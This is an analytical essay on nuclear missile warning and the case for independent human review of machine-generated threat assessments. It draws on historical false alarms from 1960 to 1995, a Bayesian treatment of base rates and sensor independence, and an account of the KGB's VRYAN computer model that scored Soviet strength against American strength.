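# Machine Threat Assessments and Human Judgement in Nuclear Warning

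## Nuclear warning, strategic assessment and the question of a human check

Nuclear warning is the work of detecting whether a nuclear attack is under way or being prepared. Nuclear-armed states do this with satellites, radars, computers, intelligence services and officers who keep watch around the clock. The American system grew from radars that the military built in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers. It has long relied on computers because readings from sensors all over the world must be combined within minutes. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote that nobody could do the job without computers. They added that trained people judge the data at every step, and that only people can order a response.

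Even if both statements are true, it is unclear how much the people's judgement adds when their only evidence is what the computers show them. So the question is whether someone should independently check a machine's conclusion about a nuclear threat against other evidence before anyone acts on it.

### From the sensor to the president

The American warning chain is the best documented. It starts when infrared satellites detect the hot plume of a large rocket, which they can do about a minute after launch, according to the timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). The satellites send the data to ground stations, and the system compares the plume's signature with those of earlier missile launches.

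Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines the 2011 rulebook for nuclear warning, which he obtained from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. Some of it may be out of date, but the three basic tasks it describes are unlikely to have changed. Detection picks out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination separates launches that threaten the United States or its interests from those that do not. Notification sends the result to the command centres. Programs do much of the first two tasks, so they have often computed that an object is a missile, or that it is heading for North America, before any person has made that judgement. Some of this software counts as AI in an old-fashioned sense. Participants in the workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial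 Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) noted that the United States uses rule-based programs to combine data for early warning.

The results go simultaneously to STRATCOM in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado that assesses attacks on North America. About four minutes after launch, on Blair's timeline, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must make their own judgement and state their confidence (none, medium or high) that a nuclear attack is coming. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the president will probably hear of the warning if the teams' confidence is high enough and other intelligence supports them, especially if the country is already in a crisis with the suspected attacker.

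Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere provide a second check, and can detect intercontinental missiles in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch. The military calls this pairing of heat sensors and radar "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains as the use of two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. Something that fools a heat sensor will probably not fool a radar at the same moment. The two sources are independent of each other, but both are machines. A president under pressure could also order a launch before the radar data arrive.

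A series of conference calls connects the duty officers to the president, and in 1980 it had three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate an ambiguous detection. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences on possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980, on top of thousands of routine ones. Four threat assessment conferences were held in the same period, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

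In one of those four cases, a computer program produced an alarming projection, and people decided first to take it seriously and then to dismiss it. In mid-March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. For one of them, the computed "fan" of possible impact points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon called a conference, which ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. A White House memo, the National Security Archive's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), credits the duty officers with quickly sorting out the "anomalies" in the computer displays.

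The American chain ends with the president, who alone can order the use of the country's nuclear weapons. Advisers may join the call, but the president need not listen to them and may also choose to wait. The trade outlet Army Recognition describes a similar Russian chain, in which satellite data go to a ground command post and, after verification, to a central command post. Radars track the missile, and if it is flying towards Russia, an alert goes to the national leadership.

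### Early warning and strategic assessment

The discussion so far has covered early warning, which is used to determine whether missiles are in flight. Strategic assessment is a second kind of warning, in which people work for days, months or years to determine whether an adversary intends to attack or is preparing to.

Practitioners usually call the two "tactical" and "strategic" warning, but they do not use the words consistently. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found little agreement on them inside the American intelligence agencies. The U.S. Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* adds a third category, "operational" warning, between them. In the STRATCOM rulebook, "strategic warning" can come minutes, days or longer before the fighting. Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the Department of Defense, gives the clearest account in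 *Warning Intelligence* (1987). She uses tactical warning to mean that an attack is under way, or so close that the forces are already moving or cannot be called back. Strategic warning comes early enough for a government to respond, and perhaps to prevent the war.

The evidence is also of a different kind. During the first Cold War crises, especially the Berlin blockade, American analysts began to list the things a state might do before it attacked. Each item on such a list is an indicator. When it happens, analysts have an "indication", a word Grabo liked because it means a symptom and not a certainty. No single indication shows whether a state will attack, and the state's intention can change. *Strategic Warning*, another work by Grabo, cites a study of 162 military operations with a planned starting date. About 44 per cent started late and 5 per cent early, so an analyst who knew the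 planned date would have been wrong about the start almost half the time. The evidence does not reliably improve as the day approaches, because the big troop movements, which are hard to hide, tend to come weeks ahead, and the last preparations are often quiet.

A state can have strategic warning of an attack without tactical warning. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for seven months and correctly concluded that an attack could come at any time after 1 August. It came on the night of 8 August, and their army in Manchuria had no immediate warning. A poor strategic assessment can also lead analysts to misread good tactical evidence. In June 1950 American intelligence noticed some of North Korea's final preparations but took them for exercises, because it had not expected a war.

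Most strategic assessments have been prose written by people, but in the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, also ran VRYAN, a computer model that compared Soviet with American strength. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the model was meant to warn when a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. Language models now offer another way to produce assessments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired general Shanahan (2025) worries that text from such systems, produced well outside the nuclear command, could end up in the assessments that leaders rely on.

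### False alarms, missed attacks and launch under attack

Either kind of warning can produce a false alarm, which reports an attack that is not happening, or miss an attack that the system or the analysts should have reported. For a given set of sensors, reducing one error generally means accepting more of the other. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the satellites must be sensitive enough to catch every launch, and therefore produce many detections that turn out to be harmless. The STRATCOM rulebook treats the balance as adjustable but says that no setting eliminates erroneous reports.

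The right balance between speed and accuracy depends on what a warning is for. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, American commanders accept more false reports to get faster warnings, since the usual response is to take cover. For an attack on the United States itself, the rulebook requires warning to be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that this is realistic, because information normally arrives degraded.

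Each of the two errors can also make the other more likely. Before the German invasion of May 1940, a well-placed German officer told the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set for the attack. Hitler reportedly postponed it 29 times, so many of the warnings were true when the officer gave them but false a few days later. When the last warning came, the Dutch did not even put their forces on alert.

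A false alarm is so dangerous in the nuclear case because a country may choose to launch under attack, or launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles after the sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions the enemy knows, so a president who waits may lose them. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the alternative is to "ride out" the attack and answer with whatever survives. American policy allows both. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) says the country retains the ability to launch under attack but does not depend on it, and tells planners to reduce any pressure to use it.

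Critics think the option to launch under attack does little except make mistakes possible. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the United States would retaliate against a real attack in any case, so the option makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. This seems right about whether to retaliate, but it does not show that waiting is safe. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts soon after the first detection, and the attack might destroy the silos as well. But it is unclear what a quick launch would achieve. William Odom, a White House aide under President Carter, objected that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" and advised dropping the option (National Security Archive, 2019), but the government kept it.

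Without launch under attack, most false alarms would end when nothing landed. A mistaken strategic assessment has no set time by which events would disprove it, and the rash response to it is to strike first rather than to launch under attack.

### What "human review" can mean

Under official Department of Defense policy, a person must stay "in the loop" wherever an action is critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons, whether the action informs that decision or carries it out. "In the loop" can refer to three quite different jobs.

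A person may only relay the machine's result. Under the 2011 rulebook, crews who warn of missile attacks on forces abroad work from written release criteria, and failing to send out an event that meets them counts as a "mission failure". In peacetime the operator has to take two separate actions to release a report, which guards against accidental release but doesn't require the operator to judge whether an attack is plausible. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bomber force, was in much the same position. He was instructed to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. When a faulty chip produced a false indication, the crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

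A person may instead hold a veto. The NORAD commander had one in 1980, since his judgement that there was no threat ended a display conference. The president has the largest veto, and Dumbacher calls the president the final check on the military, the intelligence agencies and their machines. But someone with a veto may have no evidence beyond the machine's own report.

Finally, a person may form a separate judgement, from evidence or reasoning that the machine did not supply. Strategic Air Command moved some way towards this after the June 1980 alerts. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare data received directly from the sensors with data received through NORAD. This would have exposed the bad chip, because the direct feeds showed no missiles. It would not expose a fault in a satellite, which could appear on both displays. To catch such a fault, someone needs to know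 things the sensors cannot register, such as what the adversary has been doing for the past six months. Grabo thought analysts who follow a country in depth usually understand a crisis far better than the watch officers who handle the incoming traffic.

Such analysts rarely have the power to stop anything, and the people who do rarely have months of background. An independent human screen, as meant here, requires a separate judgement before anyone acts. Current promises of human control do not show whether such a screen exists. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had endorsed statements that humans should control nuclear decisions, but that there was no agreement on what this means in practice.

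### The argument for an independent screen

The case for requiring such a screen has five premises.

1. A machine-generated assessment can be wrong without showing it, as on 9 November 1979, when, in records that the National Security Archive has published, American warning screens showed 1,400 approaching Soviet missiles that nobody had launched.
2. A model of what an adversary intends rests on assumptions about that adversary, and its output hides them.
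3. People can catch some of these errors, as the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov did with a satellite alarm in 1983.
4. Their check can stay independent of the machine.
5. The check costs less, in delay and in missed attacks, than it saves in false alarms.

Therefore, independent human judgement should screen machine-generated threat assessments before anyone acts on them.

The argument might succeed for strategic assessment and fail for early warning, or the other way round. Shanahan notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide in a launch on warning, but days or weeks in other crises. The workshop's participants were less worried about AI outputs that people have time to validate. Both points favour a check on strategic assessments. But errors in those assessments are harder to discover. An error in early warning comes to light within the half-hour a missile takes to arrive,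 while a wrong assessment of an adversary's intentions can stand for years without being refuted, and the person who checks it may never find out whether it was right.

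## Why most missile-attack alarms are false

No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so every alarm of such an attack has been false. Some of these alarms came from bad equipment or careless procedures. But most alarms would be false even with excellent sensors, because attacks are so rare.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

How likely an attack is after an alarm depends on two things. The base rate is how likely the attack was before the alarm. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the alarm is if there is an attack than if there isn't. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines them. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

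odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. An alarm multiplies the starting odds of one to a million by 990, raising them to about one to 1,000, so the chance of an attack is still only about 0.1 per cent.

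Counting days gives the same answer. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, we would expect one attack and 1,000 false alarms. The sensor's 99 per cent is therefore not the probability that an alarm is right.

The imaginary sensor is also better than the real American system was around 1980. The counts in Hart and Goldwater average about one missile display conference on a possible threat every four days, and one threat assessment conference every 137 days. If 99 per cent of real attacks would have led to a threat assessment conference, then with the same base rate, such a conference meant there was roughly one chance in 7,000 that an attack was under way. A missile display conference was almost no evidence of an attack, since it multiplied the odds by less than four.

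All of this is illustrative, because nobody knows the true base rate. There have been no nuclear missile attacks to count, so any estimate has to come from a judgement about the adversary.

### A second sensor, a shared fault and a crisis

If a second sensor of the same quality also gives an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990, to almost one to one. The chance of an attack is then about 50 per cent.

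This depends heavily on the sensors being independent. Suppose a shared fault, such as an error in software both sensors use, makes the second sensor repeat half of the first one's false alarms. A second alarm is then 99 per cent likely if there is an attack and 50 per cent likely if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 2, so the second alarm raises the chance of an attack from 0.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Someone who assumed the sensors were independent would overestimate that chance by a factor of about 250.

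If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack that day to one in 1,000, a single alarm is enough to raise it to about 50 per cent. The table gives the chance of an attack in each case.

| What the sensors report | Ordinary day (1 in 1,000,000) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, shared fault | 0.2% | 66% |
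| One alarm, second independent sensor silent | 0.001% | 1% |

The last row is important in the real cases below. In an attack, a good second sensor would almost certainly have given an alarm, so its silence cuts the odds of an attack about a hundredfold. A shared fault matters much less here. Even with the fault in the example, silence from the second sensor during a crisis would lower the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. This reasoning holds only if the second sensor is working, and an attacker may try to jam or destroy it.

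Both columns of the table assume the same sensor and differ only in the belief about the adversary. That belief is a strategic assessment, and it sets the odds of attack that officers should start from when they interpret an alarm. An assessment that raises the chance of attack from one in a million to one in 1,000 moves the odds slightly more than the alarm does. If that assessment is wrong, one false alarm leaves the duty officer about as confident of an attack as two independent alarms would have without the assessment, and radar cannot reveal the error.

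A crisis can still be a good reason to take an alarm more seriously. If the danger really has risen that much, the alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and an officer who dismissed it because past alarms had been false would be wrong about half the time.

Officials may be more likely to believe a false alarm when they already fear an attack. Chatham House, the London research institute, argues that fear of an American attack made the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 more credible. Scott Sagan of Stanford University makes a similar point about the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) summarises his argument that serious political tension, or Soviet missile tests at the same moment, might have made officials jumpier and led them to launch the bombers or do something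 worse.

### The moon and other objects

Some false alarms begin when a warning system misidentifies a real object as a missile. The first well-known case involved the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of giant radars that the United States planned for Greenland, Alaska and Britain after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, the Air Force wanted the system to reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere.

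The site at Thule, Greenland, sent out two flat fans of radar beams, one above the other. When an object crossed them, a computer estimated its path. The planners also wanted tracking radars there, partly to reduce false alarms, but money was short and Thule began operating on 1 October 1960 without any.

Four days later the moon rose into the beams. Its echoes set off a level five alarm at NORAD, the highest level at the time. But a real attack should also have produced predicted points of impact, and none appeared, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, confirms that Strategic Air Command did the same. A later clue was that the object took 20 minutes to move from the lower fan to the upper one, while planners expected a missile's whole flight to last 33 to 46 minutes.

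Other accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, until an engineer named Holmes hears the signals described over the telephone and realises that the pulses have gone to the moon and back in 2.6 seconds. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the system's certainty of an attack as 99.9 per cent, and notes that some sources describe calm and others panic. A former Thule technician recalls in Radomes' *BMEWS* that the doors of NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain stayed shut for hours, but the headquarters there did not open until 1966. The two official histories are probably closer to the truth, though it is unclear how many minutes the staff needed.

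The check at Thule worked, but it wasn't very independent, because the missing impact points were a gap in the output of the same system that had raised the alarm. People added their knowledge of what a report of a real attack should contain.

Engineers soon made the receivers filter out the moon. Then equipment for testing the receivers and vehicles driving near the reflectors caused false alarms. These were easier to dismiss, because they appeared in only one fan. Satellites and their fragments caused the next false alarms, and these crossed both fans. Engineers had fixed that too by July 1961, but they could fix each cause only after it had produced a false alarm. Wright worries about causes so rare that they have not yet occurred.

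Objects in orbit were still causing false alarms in 1979. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, the White House aide who later argued against launch under attack. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) reported that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have brought the defense secretary and the national security adviser into the call. The officer considered doing so but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

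Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The phrase is easy to misread, because a sensor can be working perfectly and have detected something real even when an attack is unlikely. A few weeks earlier, another radar, PARCS, had reported a track with high confidence, and the report was accurate, but the object was a piece of space debris.

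PARCS had also been the source of an alarm in June 1978, this time because of a computer error that NORAD took seven minutes to find. But Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, wrote that an attack had looked very unlikely from the beginning, because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence. If the missiles had been real, other sensors should already have reported them. This is an example of the last row of the table, since the officers could discount the alarm before they knew what had caused it.

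### Exercise data in the live system

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought mistakes about real objects could happen again because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. But in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO judged that the Air Force could have prevented the period's two most serious failures, which happened inside NORAD's computers.

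On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The data came from software for testing the computers, and it remains unclear how they entered the live system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Press reports at the time blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

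The fullest account of the alarm is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), which contains a report from the defense secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter. NORAD's display included more than 200 incoming missiles launched from submarines. The data were meant to resemble a mass attack, and the staff couldn't immediately tell that the alarm was false. The system also automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

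Within sixty seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. Some sensors sent data directly to them as well as to NORAD. The satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles, and both were working normally. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and adds that the test data ran for three.

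In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces raised their alert. Kimball (2019), in the Arms Control Association's magazine, writes that American bombers and missiles went to full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown's version is probably right, because he was writing a top-secret report to the president less than two weeks after the event, though he had some reason to be reassuring.

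The most famous story about these alarms also has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour, since that alarm began at 2:26 in the morning.

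Whichever date is correct, the story is weaker evidence for human judgement than it may seem. Brzezinski waited for confirmation before he called the president, but he was convinced that the United States had to hit back until news from the other sensors changed his mind.

Before the accident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received the money. Afterwards, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test facility away from the live system.

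### The failed chip

On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false alarm. The chip was in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent test messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more.

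Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch but also could not see what its own equipment was sending out. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. A little later, the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't build up as they would in an attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Checking how the numbers built up would have been of little use in November, when the false data came from a planned attack scenario, but the sensors showed that both alarms were false.

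Stopping the reactions took longer than recognising the mistake. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the routine for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no missiles were coming, and it stayed up for several hours.

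On 6 June, NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning recurred. This time the command posts handled it without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), though some bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater thought that people had corrected the machine's error and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. But there had been "an air of confusion" once the officers knew the data were wrong, and the senators asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Their worry seems fair, because people who see false attacks for three days learn to look for a fault, and an enemy who could feed in false data might exploit that.

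Journalists also raised the danger that Soviet officers might detect the American crews preparing their aircraft and mistake this for the start of an attack. A defense official would only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. In terms of Bayes' rule, a false alarm in one country can raise the starting odds of attack in the other country's assessment, because it sets off real precautions.

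NORAD changed the line-check messages so that they no longer resembled warnings, and added programs to check its outgoing messages. Brown still told Carter to expect an unrelated fault to cause another false alert some day. In 1985 GAO testified that the false events had not stopped.

### A real rocket and no attack

In other cases the sensors correctly detect a rocket launch, but it isn't an attack, as in the Soviet exercise of March 1980. The best-known example came on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a Black Brant research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase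 connects the president to his commanders. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

Chatham House includes this incident among its cases of near nuclear use, but the danger was probably smaller than the popular story suggests, and Russia may not have come close to launching anything. The briefcase story rests largely on Yeltsin's own word, and opening the briefcase only starts a consultation, which can end with a decision to do nothing. Relations with the United States were friendly, so nuclear war was unlikely to begin with, and a single rocket would be an odd way to start one. The usual reply is that one missile, exploding at high altitude, could blind Russia's radars before the main attack. That makes the alarm understandable, but there was no sign of a main attack.

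The missing notice may be the most useful part of the case. If a crew knows a rocket is due, an alarm at the expected time and place is about as probable without an attack as with one. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the alarm is very weak evidence of an attack. Without the notice, the same radar track is strong evidence of one. Neither the radar nor its computer could have supplied the information in the notice. Chatham House concludes that sharing information helps prevent misunderstandings even between states on good terms.

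### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology, the pairing of satellites with radars, is the main American protection against false alarms. While the satellites were being developed in the 1960s, their supporters expected them to lengthen the warning of an attack over the North Pole from 15 minutes to perhaps 27. Wainstein and colleagues recount that supporters also valued the satellites for providing evidence, "confirmatory or not", from a different kind of system.

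A second alarm keeps most of its weight under Bayes' rule when one alarm comes from a radar and the other from a heat-sensing satellite, because the two rely on different physics. The moon reflects radar pulses but has no hot plume like a rocket's for a satellite to detect. Sunlight can set off a heat sensor but leaves no track on a radar. Two radars of the same design, or two satellites of the same type, might share a fault and make the same errors. A sensor with fewer false alarms also helps because its alarms have a higher likelihood ratio. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software meant to achieve this by reducing false missile tracks.

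But independent sensors are not enough if their data pass through the same computer before anyone sees them. In November 1979 and June 1980, the satellites and radars worked correctly. The errors arose in the equipment that processed their data or sent out the results, and an officer who saw only NORAD's version could not have detected them.

Direct lines from the sensors to the command posts saved the situation, but only some sensors had them. In 1980, the satellites and the newer coastal radars, which watched for submarine missiles, sent their data straight to all four main command posts. Every other sensor, including the BMEWS radars, reported only to NORAD. In an attack with intercontinental missiles, the other command posts could check the satellite data themselves, but they depended on NORAD's computers for most of the radar evidence.

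Hart and Goldwater also asked officers and officials whether the command that judges whether an attack is under way should be independent of the one that manages the response. Nobody they spoke to disagreed with keeping the two jobs apart, although the question had received almost no formal study. The senators recommended leaving the jobs separate.

Checking a satellite's warning against radar doesn't help much when someone has launched a missile, because both sensors can correctly detect a launch that isn't an attack. After a few minutes, the radar track will show where the missile is going, but not why anyone fired it. Until the track is clear, officers have to rely on what they already believe about the other side's intentions.

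## The Soviet computer model that scored the danger of attack

The KGB used VRYAN, a computer model of Soviet and American strength, to try to put a number on the danger of an American attack. The KGB took a low Soviet score as a warning that the Americans might strike first. The fullest account is in a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015 but blacked out many passages, including most of those that would identify who had described the model.

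The model's name, VRYAN, is short for the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Without the word for "surprise", the abbreviation becomes RYaN, the usual name for a KGB programme. Unlike the model, which compared strength, the programme had officers abroad collect signs that an attack was coming. PFIAB calls both VRYAN, so it is sometimes unclear which one it means.

### How the model scored Soviet power

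Soviet experts called the balance between the two sides the "correlation of forces". In military calculations this could be a simple ratio, such as one side's warheads to the other's. More broadly, the term covered whatever made a country strong, including its economy and morale.

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure changes in the broader balance. According to PFIAB, the KGB told the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could not assess the balance without such a model because Western technology was advancing and relations with the United States had become so complex. The Politburo approved, and the model went into use in 1979.

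Military and economic specialists built the model around a database of 40,000 weighted elements. PFIAB did not know what the individual elements were. The specialists reportedly took them from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War, so that war was the model's reference case. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from economists and military experts elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

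Nobody outside has seen the formula. A weighted model of this kind would normally multiply each factor by its weight and add up the results for each country. Since the KGB's model fixed American power at 100, the calculation was probably something like this:

Soviet score = 100 × (weighted total for the Soviet Union ÷ weighted total for the United States)

PFIAB reports what the KGB's experts thought the different scores meant.

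| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The experts didn't think the Soviet Union had to be as strong as the United States to be safe. But the scale was relative, so the Soviet score could fall even as the country grew stronger, if the United States grew faster. A score of 45 would have fallen to 40 if American power had grown by an eighth and Soviet power had stayed the same.

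The KGB was at first somewhat optimistic that technological progress would gradually improve the Soviet position, but the score fell instead. PFIAB gives no earlier scores, so it is unclear how fast the score fell, but the results seem to have been discouraging well before 1984. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, wrote in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) that in early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a computer program to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports based on the model.

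### From weakness to danger

The score measured strength and contained no direct evidence of American intentions. The KGB's analysts inferred the danger of an attack from Soviet weakness because they assumed that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. PFIAB quotes a 1988 American intelligence estimate that traced this assumption to a widespread Soviet belief that clear American superiority was "inherently unstable".

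Many of the KGB's senior specialists on the United States apparently had serious reservations about what Yuri Andropov, the agency's head, was saying about the American threat. But KGB officers in Moscow generally agreed that the United States might strike if it became much stronger, and many thought events were moving that way. A group of technocrats reportedly persuaded Andropov that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and science.

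In private, Andropov was less sure that superiority would lead to war. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German minister for state security, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to "check" the Soviet Union and then declare "checkmate" without fighting, but said he might be wrong. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer quote these remarks in their commentary in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated files from Mielke's ministry, the Stasi. If Andropov was right, a low score meant that blackmail was coming rather than a nuclear attack, and nobody could tell the two apart from a ratio of strength. Two years later the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

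It is also unclear what would have happened if the score had fallen below 40. According to PFIAB, the KGB and the military leadership would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks, but the censors removed the beginning of that sentence, so it may be only one informant's opinion. PFIAB writes that the model apparently had no link to any military operational plan. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores, and did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

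The claim about an attack within weeks is therefore weak but not absurd. Soviet military writers held that the side that launched its nuclear weapons first would have an overwhelming advantage, and in exercises Soviet forces regularly pre-empted a large NATO strike that was about to begin. But that doctrine was for when an attack seemed imminent, and it didn't cover how a government should respond when an index dropped from 41 to 39.

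PFIAB suspected that the model appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A model that claimed a scientific basis and put a number on a confusing balance might have seemed very credible to them. This is plausible, but the board cites no statement by any leader to support it, and there is some evidence against it. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) mentions that Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in the Communist Party's international department, said the Kremlin should not trust computer systems that scientists had devised. The Politburo may simply have approved the model because the KGB said it couldn't do its job without one.

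PFIAB thought an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. It pointed to American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to achieve their military objectives. These results suggest that Soviet planners had good reason to worry about a surprise attack, whatever they thought of the model. They don't confirm the score of 45, because counting the warheads that survive an attack is much narrower than measuring a country's military, political and economic power.

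### The search for signs of an attack

In May 1981 Andropov told a major KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB had until then mainly reported on American political intentions, but strategic military intelligence became its top priority. Andropov gave a special KGB institute until November to produce the first reporting requirements, although its staff asked for more time. According to PFIAB, some officers in the field thought the short deadlines had led to badly conceived requirements.

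When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, KGB and military intelligence officers in at least two Soviet missions abroad had to watch American installations for signs of mobilisation. They reported frequently to Moscow until his burial five days later. Andropov succeeded Brezhnev, and in February 1983 the KGB's London station received a "permanent operational assignment" to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear attack.

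Schaefer and colleagues list some of the seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks that came with it. The officers were to identify possible places of evacuation and shelter, find out how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people who would take part in a nuclear decision, as well as the heads of churches and banks. Moscow thought that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack. It wanted a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new.

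These instructions became public through Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was also a British agent. In 1991 he and the historian Christopher Andrew published them in English but reproduced only the first page of the Russian original. KGB annual reports and files from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria have since supported much of his account.

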